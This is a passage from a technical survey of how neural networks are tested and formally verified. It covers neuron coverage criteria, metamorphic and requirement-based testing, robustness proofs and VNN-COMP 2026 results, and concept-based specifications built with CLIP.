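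*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing probably found faults because an adversarial search generated its inputs, not because of the coverage itself. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues examined whether networks improve after retraining on tests generated to raise coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that quality did not rise with coverage, and that the coverage-driven method was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

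One possible explanation is that neurons are the wrong thing to count. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so activating it doesn't show which of these concepts a test has covered. Researchers still disagree about how common such neurons are. But even if every neuron stood for one concept, coverage would ignore combinations of concepts. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture containing both covers both neurons, even if no test has shown the network a stop sign on an empty road.

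### Newer criteria

Researchers have since tried to measure more than single neurons. Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together, without requiring testers to choose a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure.

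For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To prevent such drops, a test counts only if it raises the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If the tests with ±10 come first, the other two don't count and the result is 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

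Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested older and newer coverage criteria on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage seems to respond mainly to whether an input is new, not to whether it reveals an error. Coverage was a better measure of variety. It tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they covered the categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs, by 3.35% or 4.56% (the paper gives both figures).

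Some measures don't count neurons at all. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, combine several of them in one program:

- Surprise adequacy measures how much a test input's activations differ from those on the training data.
- Input distribution coverage measures how many combinations of features the test set contains, using features that a separate network has learned from the data.
- Boundary coverage measures how well the tests explore the inputs where the network's answer switches from one class to another.
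- A mutation score is the share of deliberately damaged copies of the network that the tests can tell apart from the original.

Input distribution coverage comes closest to addressing the problem of rare combinations, and Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with finding faults. However, its features don't necessarily match concepts that people have words for. A mutation score measures whether the tests detect deliberately inserted faults, which may differ from the errors that remain after training. Kao and colleagues say that engineers in industry find these measures hard to use because each one requires its own software and preparation, and some have no public code.

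### Testing with a known change

Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem by comparing two outputs of the same network. The tester chooses a change $C$ to the input and works out which change $D$ it should cause in the output. The test passes if

$$f(C(x)) = D(f(x)).$$

If $C$ darkens a photograph slightly, $D$ leaves the class unchanged. If $C$ mirrors a road scene, $D$ reverses the steering angle. Neither test needs a label, but the second may not be valid on a road with lanes, because mirroring also switches the side on which people drive.

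The brightness tests in *DeepXplore* show how many failures this can produce. Pei and colleagues treated disagreement between networks as a sign of error. The networks always agreed on the starting picture, so a later disagreement means that at least one network changed its answer when only the brightness had changed. From 2,000 road scenes, the tests produced 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for each of three driving networks.

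Many of these failures may not be faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, which applies metamorphic tests to driving networks. Many of the resulting road scenes were completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. Nobody could work out the steering angle from a white image, so a wrong answer on one is not evidence about the network. A metamorphic test is valid only if the correct answer can still be determined from the changed image, and someone has to decide how much change that allows.

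Other changes are more realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepRoad, which exposed new faults by using a generative network to add rain or snow to road scenes. In computer code, a tester can rename a variable without changing what the program does. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers, found no standard measures for such tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

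Metamorphic testing can expose a shortcut. If a classifier no longer recognises a waterbird after a tester replaces the lake behind it with a forest, it was relying on the water. But metamorphic testing doesn't catch an error that occurs both before and after the change. For example, a detector passes the test if it misses a pedestrian in both the original picture and a darkened copy.

### Generating pictures from a written requirement

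A tester who already knows which combination matters can generate pictures of it. Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements of the form "if the picture shows this, the network must do that". For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. The "if" part is the precondition, and the "must" part is the postcondition, which serves as the test oracle. The requirement is deliberately set below perfect driving. It doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a network that violates it has clearly made a mistake.

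The method, called RBT4DNN, has four steps:

1. Software labels each training picture with the terms used in the requirements, such as "within 10 metres" or "has feathers".
2. For each requirement, it selects the training pictures that meet the precondition and uses them to adapt an image generator called Flux. This took about 50 to 80 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.
3. The adapted generator produces new pictures from the text of the precondition.
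4. The network under test processes the pictures, and a short program checks each output against the postcondition.

The main experiments used 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving, with 1,000 pictures per requirement and ten repetitions. To check that the pictures met the preconditions, Mozumder and colleagues trained a classifier for each term. According to these classifiers, 91.9% of the pictures met them overall, but only 82.3% of the driving pictures did. The classifiers mistakenly rejected some driving pictures that clearly met the precondition.

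The tests found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. In ten cases, more than 10% of the tests failed, and the researchers inspected 30 failures from each, 300 in total. They judged every picture realistic and disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7% of them. But the pictures came from their own method, and they did not check the passing tests in the same way. This matters because a pass on a picture that doesn't meet the precondition is no evidence that the network satisfies the requirement.

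Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, but they divide by all tests rather than by failures. This matters most for the requirement to accelerate when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of those tests failed, and none of the 30 inspected failures met the precondition. Every picture showed a vehicle too close in front, so the network may have been right not to accelerate. By the $3/n$ bound, at most about 10% of this requirement's failures were valid. When the researchers adapted the generator again without pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only 1 test in 1,000 failed, and its picture didn't meet the precondition either.

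Some failures showed that the requirement needed refining. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the inspected pictures the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest including the distance to the light in the requirement.

In a further experiment, three classifiers of everyday photographs passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for four requirements about animals. One requirement was that an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must be some kind of bird. All three failed on some pictures of insects on large flowers because they could give only one answer, and for a moth on a daisy that answer was "daisy". Whether that is an error depends on what the developers want.

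In RBT4DNN, Mozumder and colleagues test concepts in the picture, treating the network as a black box and checking only its output. If a network fails to report glasses on a generated face, the test shows the error but not whether an inner layer detected the glasses and a later layer lost them, or whether no layer detected them. A concept probe could help distinguish these cases. The test also can't reveal a concept-level error that leaves the output correct, as with the stop sign that lost its octagon.

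Comparing pictures can still suggest why a network fails. When Mozumder and colleagues compared faces where the network missed the glasses with faces where it found them, gender seemed to play a part. They had few examples of each, so this is only a suspicion to follow up.

### A failure rate for a stated distribution

Only testing provides a measured failure rate. A random sample of labelled cases shows how often a network will be wrong in use, with a known uncertainty. If the network fails on 12 of 1,000 independent cases, its estimated failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Neuron coverage and counts of rule breaches don't measure this rate. Neither does a pass rate on generated pictures, because a generator doesn't produce situations at the rates they occur on the road.

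An error rate measured by testing is valid only for the distribution that the test cases came from. The detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. It would miss about 3.5% of pedestrians on a route where 2% are largely hidden and the rest are fully visible, and 7.8% on a crowded route where 20% are largely hidden.

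## What can formal verification prove about a network?

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, the demand that every picture in a small neighbourhood of a given one keeps its class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write it as

$$\forall x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)\;\; \forall j \neq i:\quad F_i(x') - F_j(x') > 0.$$

Here $F_i(x')$ is the network's score for class $i$ on picture $x'$, where $i$ is the class the network gives to the original picture $x$. The set $B(x,\varepsilon)$ contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The formula means that class $i$ has the highest score for every picture in this set.

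Pixel values usually have 256 levels, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255 lets each value go up or down by one level. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. Its neighbourhood contains up to $3^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, and a person would see no difference between any of them.

### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Take a toy network with one input $x$ and two neurons. Both are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with 0:

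$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-2), \qquad d = 1 + h_1 - h_2.$$

Let $d$ be the score for "person" minus the score for "no person". The network reports a person when $d > 0$. At $x = 2$, $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $d = 2$.

The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of the next number from it.

| | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
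|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 4 |
| $h_1$ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 |
| Bounds on $d$ | 1 to 2.5 | −1 to 4 |
| True range of $d$ | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bounds prove that the network always reports a person, because $d$ can't be less than 1. For $\varepsilon = 2$, they prove nothing, although the network is robust there too. The lower bound of −1 combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires $x \le 1$, with $h_2 = 2$, which requires $x = 4$, and no single input produces both.

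A bound below 0 doesn't prove there is a fault either. If the constant in $d$ were −0.5 instead of 1, the bounds for $\varepsilon = 2$ would be −2.5 to 2.5, and the network really would miss the person whenever $x$ is below 1.5. Interval bounds can't distinguish this case from the original one, where the network has no such fault.

Tighter bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For $x$ between 0 and 4, $h_2$ is never more than $x/2$, and $h_1$ is never less than $\alpha(x-1)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

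$$d \;\ge\; 1 + \alpha(x-1) - \frac{x}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this bound still drops to −1, but with $\alpha = 1/2$ the terms in $x$ cancel and leave $d \ge 0.5$, which proves the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

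### Splitting neurons into cases

Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its sum. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear and the verifier can calculate the exact range of $d$. For $\varepsilon = 2$, the toy network has four cases.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
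| on | on | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| off | on | none | – |

The smallest value across all the cases is 1, so the property holds. If a case had included a negative value, the verifier could have returned an input from that case as a counterexample.

The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so ten neurons give 1,024 and $n$ neurons give $2^n$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast.

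A verifier can usually skip most of the cases. A neuron needs no split if it stays on or off throughout the neighbourhood, as the first neuron does for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. One split can also settle other neurons. For example, when the second neuron is on, $x$ is at least 2, so the first must be on too. Most leading verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They split one neuron, calculate bounds for both halves, and split again only where the bounds don't yet prove the property. A larger $\varepsilon$ leaves more neurons undecided and makes the bounds looser, so verification usually takes more splits.

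### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory. A verifier that uses only interval bounds is sound but incomplete, because it may return "unknown". Splitting every undecided ReLU makes the method complete in principle.

The gap between the two kinds is large in practice. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the problems in the main track, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN.

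An adversarial attack is neither sound nor complete as a way of proving robustness, since failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that none exists. SobolBox, another entry, estimates the range of outputs from samples and reports that the property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. These answers were usually right on the small networks SobolBox could handle, but they are not proofs, and its developer describes them as unsound.

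A verifier can give wrong answers even when its method is sound, because verifiers contain bugs and many of them reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones. The competition penalizes wrong answers, including reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one such penalty, on a benchmark built to expose unsound verifiers, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94.

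Wrong proofs are hard to notice when no other verifier can find a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported a proof for every problem, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. On another benchmark, ACT received penalties on 7 of 72 problems. Its perfect score on the first benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it can verify transformers. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

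### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of about 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary.

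Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original proofs took days, and some attempts didn't finish. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition with a limit of 116 seconds each.

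The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. It lists the average time limit where limits varied or where Ladner and colleagues give only a total.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
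|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
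| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, but some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The traffic sign networks are unusual in restricting most of their weights to −1 and +1, and no verifier proved anything about them.

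The overall figure of 94% also depends on which problems people chose. Almost a third were about the chatbot filters, and without these α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and all entrants could tune their settings to each benchmark. But several image benchmarks exclude the pictures that are easiest to verify.

Six classifiers trained to make proofs easier are a better guide to ordinary pictures. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, tried to verify each of them on 10,000 test pictures with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture. One classifier was right on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and provably kept the right class on 66.0% with an $\varepsilon$ of 2/255. A classifier of the same design, trained for the stronger guarantee of 8/255, made many more ordinary mistakes. It was right on only 57.2% of the pictures and provably robust on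 35.5%.

The competition also included an object detector, although its input pictures were only 52 by 52 pixels and its main part was much smaller than in the original YOLOv2. The property to prove was that, after any small change to the picture, the detector still places at least one box on the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. If the objects were people, such a proof would guarantee that no small change to the picture makes the detector miss a pedestrian it had detected.

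### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian" in pixels

The ACAS Xu networks receive quantities such as the speed and course of two aircraft, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is far away" as an inequality. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and no inequality on pixel values picks out the pictures that show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) puts the difficulty as a formula with two gaps:

$$\forall x \in\, ?\,, \quad \Phi?\,(f(x)).$$

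The first gap is defining the set of pictures, and the second is defining what the network should output for them. Every grid of pixel values is an image, but few show anything meaningful.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. This matters in practice because ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply, even if engineers could understand the network's inner workings. They also reject the training set as a substitute for a specification, because it is incomplete and may not be representative. Yet *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*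 (2023) points out that neural networks are used partly because they can learn tasks that nobody knows how to specify in detail.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the most common approach is to use small regions around the training examples in place of the set of realistic inputs.

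These regions leave out almost all possible images, including many that show nearly the same scene. Suppose a pedestrian in dark trousers moves one pixel to the left in front of a pale wall. Some pixels along the edge of the trousers may change by 150 levels, but an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 allows a change of only 8, so the new image would be outside the region.

Geng and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, even if a verifier could prove local robustness around every training picture, the proofs would cover none of the test pictures. A neighbourhood can be proved robust only if it contains no adversarial examples, and in their illustration the nearest adversarial example was closer to the training picture than a typical test picture was.

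Another method defines a region by which neurons are on and off. For each digit, it records the neurons that are almost always on, or almost always off, for training pictures of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as that digit. These proofs covered up to 84% of the test pictures.

However, the pattern comes from the network itself, so the proof shows only that the network treats similar activations alike. At one setting, 7,815 of the 10,000 test pictures matched the pattern for their own digit, but there were 24 matches with a different digit's pattern. If a network confuses a mannequin with a person early on, the mannequin may match the pattern for "person", and the proof will apply to that mistake too. Proofs around single pictures have the same weakness, and the two vision transformers in the competition misclassify about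 40% of unaltered test pictures.

### Proofs about lighting, camera movement and generated pictures

Some specifications cover changes that could happen in the real world instead of arbitrary pixel changes. An engineer can describe a uniform change in brightness with a single number $b$ and put an extra layer in front of the network that adds $b$ to every pixel. The verifier then has one varying input instead of thousands, which can make proofs possible for much larger changes. Such a proof covers every brightness level in the range, whereas a metamorphic test tries only a few. However, the proof applies to only one scene and doesn't cover uneven changes, such as a shadow across half the road.

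Movement is harder to describe because it changes which objects fall on which pixels. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed 3D model of indoor scenes to calculate the highest and lowest value of each pixel as a camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved that the predicted class stays the same in 93 of 100 problems and found counterexamples in 6. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 1/4,000 of a degree. The counterexamples are hard to interpret because the pixel ranges include combinations of values that no camera position would produce.

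A generative network can represent richer variation. In one benchmark, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to a classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one and varies the generator's settings instead of the pixels. Several verifiers solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8.

Another generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. Four other settings control the surroundings. This specification requires the estimate to be close to the chosen distance, so it includes the right answer. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. These counterexamples don't show whether the estimate was wrong or the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance. The pictures were at most 64 by 64 pixels.

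*CAMUS* proposes including a driving simulator in the proof. When an engineer sets the simulator to place a pedestrian on the road, the pixels it draws define "pedestrian" for the proof. The verifier would need a mathematical description of at least part of the simulator, and any proof would apply only to simulated pedestrians.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network to define a concept. For example, the specification can require the driving network to slow down whenever a network trained to recognise stop signs detects one. If the stop-sign network misses a sign, the specification doesn't apply, so the proof doesn't rule out the car driving on. Specifications written in concepts face a similar problem, because "leg", like "stop sign", has no definition in pixels.

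### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary programs used to require years of expert work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to make them much cheaper. He argued that a language model's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a large software verification project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries can't crash under stated conditions, according to a news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude wrote the specifications from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The guarantees apply only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each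 proof.

Ordinary software can also lack a specification, which makes its bugs much harder to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to infer from the code the rule the program should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of having a specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which was also a strong hint about where to look.

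AI has also made network verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track without penalties. But network verifiers already found proofs automatically, so human labour was a smaller obstacle than computing time and the lack of a specification.

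Better verifiers reduce computing time but don't supply the specification. Claude was able to turn existing tests into specifications because a memory error has an exact definition that applies to any program. The existing tests for a pedestrian detector are labelled pictures. Unless someone can state what the pedestrians in them have in common, specifications made from these pictures again cover only a small neighbourhood around each one.

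## Can a rule about concepts be proved instead of sampled?

A rule check covers only the pictures that somebody has collected. To prove a rule for every input in a region, a verifier needs a mathematical definition of each concept, and pixels don't supply one. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes the definitions from CLIP and states its rules in a specification language called Con_spec.

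The basic statement in Con_spec is a comparison of two concept readings, such as "wheels > ears", of the kind that Hu and colleagues later used to locate faults. A typical rule connects such a comparison with the network's output:

$$\mathrm{predict}(\text{truck}) \rightarrow (\text{wheels} > \text{ears}).$$

A network that breaks this rule may be classifying the picture as a truck for the wrong reasons. The rule compares two readings, so it needs no cut-off above which a concept counts as present. However, it also holds when the reading for wheels is very low, as long as the reading for an ear is even lower.

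Unlike the rule that a leg belongs to a person, this rule goes from the output to the concepts, so it can't detect when the network classifies a truck as a cat. Mangal and colleagues also tried rules in the other direction, such as "if there are ears, the output is not truck", but they don't report the results.

### Translating the network's activations into CLIP's space

CLIP represents both pictures and captions as vectors of 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues found a direction for "metallic" by putting the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaging the resulting vectors. This requires no labelled pictures. The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the concept's direction.

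They tested ResNet18, whose encoder turns a picture into 512 numbers of its own, called the embedding. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can translate the embeddings of many image networks into CLIP's space. If $w$ is ResNet18's embedding of a picture, its translation is

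$$z = Mw + d.$$

Mangal and colleagues fitted $M$ and $d$ on the training pictures of RIVAL10 to bring $z$ as close as possible to the vector that CLIP computes for the same picture. On the test pictures, the map had an $R^2$ of 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

The map makes verification much easier because the concept strengths, like the output of ResNet18's head (its last layer), depend on the picture only through $w$. Mangal and colleagues therefore prove that a rule holds for every picture in a set $B$ exactly when it holds for every embedding the encoder produces from $B$. A verifier that works on embeddings can ignore the encoder, which contains all of ResNet18's roughly 11 million parameters except the 5,130 in the head.

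The embeddings that real pictures produce are hard to describe. Mangal and colleagues use a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each of an embedding's 512 numbers. If the box contains every embedding from $B$, a proof for the box covers $B$. But the box also contains embeddings that no picture produces, and a counterexample may be one of them.

### The proof as a set of linear constraints

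To prove the truck rule, a solver searches the box for an embedding that breaks it. Such an embedding must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
& l_i \le w_i \le u_i && \text{for each } i,\\
& (A_{\text{truck}} - A_k)\cdot w + b_{\text{truck}} - b_k \ge 0 && \text{for every other class } k,\\
& z = Mw + d,\\
& z\cdot q_{\text{ears}} - z\cdot q_{\text{wheels}} \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line describes the box. The second makes "truck" the predicted class, where $A$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the head. In the last line, $q_{\text{ears}}$ and $q_{\text{wheels}}$ are the concept directions, scaled to length 1. Cosines would also be divided by the length of $z$, but this length is the same for both concepts and cancels. All the constraints are therefore linear, which lets solvers handle them quickly.

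If no embedding satisfies them all, the rule holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the solver can search for the embedding that maximizes $z\cdot q_{\text{ears}} - z\cdot q_{\text{wheels}}$, which Mangal and colleagues use to measure how badly the rule fails. This value is the difference between two cosines multiplied by the length of $z$, so it can exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines.

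Suppose a toy network's embedding has only two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its truck score is $3w_1$ and its cat score is $w_2$. The map to the concept space is $z_1 = 2w_1$ and $z_2 = w_1 + w_2$, where $z_1$ is the strength of "wheels" and $z_2$ the strength of "ears". The first three rows show the embeddings of three truck pictures.

| Embedding | Truck score | Cat score | Wheels | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
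| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (4, 2) | 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| **(1, 2)** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three pictures satisfy the rule. The smallest box around their embeddings has $w_1$ between 1 and 4 and $w_2$ between 0 and 2, so it also contains the embedding (1, 2). The network classifies this embedding as a truck, but "ears" is stronger than "wheels" by 1, so the solver would return it as a counterexample. However, it combines the lowest $w_1$, from one picture, with the highest $w_2$, from another, and perhaps no picture of a real truck has that embedding.

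Smaller boxes remove the problem. In a box around the first two pictures, $w_1$ is at least 1 and $w_2$ is at most 0.5, so "wheels" is stronger by at least 0.5 and the rule holds. A box around only the third picture contains one point, and the rule holds there too. But neither proof covers a new truck with the embedding (3, 1), which also satisfies the rule.

### Which rules held for ResNet18?

RIVAL10 has 18 annotated attributes, such as "wheels", "hairy" and "metallic". Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one produced 522 comparisons across the ten classes, 72 of them for trucks. The researchers tried to prove only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training pictures.

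They report results for trucks and cars, using three ways of choosing the region:

- **All predictions.** One box contains the embeddings of all pictures that ResNet18 assigns to the class.
- **Correct predictions.** One box contains only the embeddings of pictures that ResNet18 assigns to the class correctly.
- **Activation patterns.** A separate method groups the pictures by which neurons are active, and each group has its own box. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

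Each problem took a few seconds at most. Among the truck rules in the two large boxes, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large one. Violations were smaller in the box for correct predictions than in the box for all predictions. Mangal and colleagues expected this because a network should follow the rules more often when it is right. But the decrease is weak evidence about the network, because the box for correct predictions lies inside the other box, and shrinking a region can never increase the largest violation in it.

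The boxes from activation patterns had even smaller violations, and different boxes broke different rules. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every rule, and each contained a single picture. A proof for one embedding is the same as evaluating the rule on one picture, so these three proofs add nothing to an ordinary rule check. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness.

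They also tested CLIP as a classifier, without the map. Each box extended a fixed number of standard deviations from the class average in every dimension. They found a counterexample for every rule in every box. The violation was about 0.3 when the boxes extended a quarter of a standard deviation and about 6 when they extended two.

These boxes may contain very few real pictures. If the 512 numbers were independent and followed bell curves, fewer than one picture in a billion would have all of them within two standard deviations of their averages. The numbers are probably related, which would raise the share of pictures inside the boxes, but Mangal and colleagues don't report that share. They generated pictures from the centres of the boxes, and the ones for "car" had recognisable car parts.

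A box based on the highest and lowest observed values contains all the pictures used to build it, but it can leave out many new ones. Suppose we build it from 2,100 pictures, the average number per class in the training set. A new picture from the same source has a 2 in 2,101 chance of falling outside the range in a given dimension. With 512 independent dimensions, about 39% of new pictures would fall outside the box, so the proof would not apply to them.

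### Does the map measure the concept?

Even a proof that covers every real picture would be about concept strengths calculated with CLIP and the fitted map. If CLIP's direction for "wheels" is wrong, the solver can correctly prove a rule about something other than wheels. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this and respond by validating the concept strengths statistically and attempting proofs only for concepts that CLIP represents well.

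To check the strengths, they measured how often each comparison held on test pictures of the relevant class. Apart from comparisons involving "text", the rates for trucks were consistently high, with CLIP alone and with the map. But this doesn't show that CLIP can recognise the concept itself. If a picture's vector only indicates "truck", it may be closer to "wheels" than to "ears" even when a wall hides the wheels.

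Other evidence suggests that this happens. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares pictures of the same class with and without a given concept. CLIP often gave higher scores to the pictures without the concept, with failure rates of 40% to 50%. Moayeri and colleagues reported a better result on RIVAL10, an AUC of 0.8 for recognising attributes through an affine map. But their test covered all ten classes, so recognising the class would already help predict many attributes.

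In 2025 and again in 2026, Dankworth and colleagues raised the related objection that language can be ambiguous and that CLIP may be imprecise about similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon". If the caption directions for the two shapes have a cosine of 0.95, their strengths differ by at most about 0.32 in any picture. With a cosine of 0.5, the limit is 1. So when the directions are closer, a smaller error in the map can reverse the comparison.

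Restricting proofs to well-represented concepts avoids this problem but excludes rules that engineers may need, such as one about the shape of a stop sign. But Con_spec can work without CLIP because it accepts any function that assigns a strength to a concept, including a trained probe. The probes that Dankworth and colleagues trained on generated signs detected "octagon" well. A linear probe on the same embedding would also keep the constraints linear.

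It is also hard to tell an error in the map from an error in the network. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that CLIP classifies correctly but ResNet18 classifies as a ship. CLIP also classifies ResNet18's translated embedding as a ship. They cite this as evidence that the alignment is imperfect, whereas Hu and colleagues would attribute the error to the encoder. A perfect alignment would also hide some faults, because the strengths would always equal CLIP's own and could not reveal a concept that CLIP recognises but ResNet18 gets wrong.

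Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, but correct the concept strengths. CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors occupy separate parts of its space, so the researchers centre both sets by subtracting an average. They also look for the smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the network's prediction when they erase other concepts from the embedding. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" was enough, and for some deer, "forest" was enough. Both results suggest a shortcut, which a comparison between wheels and ears would not reveal.

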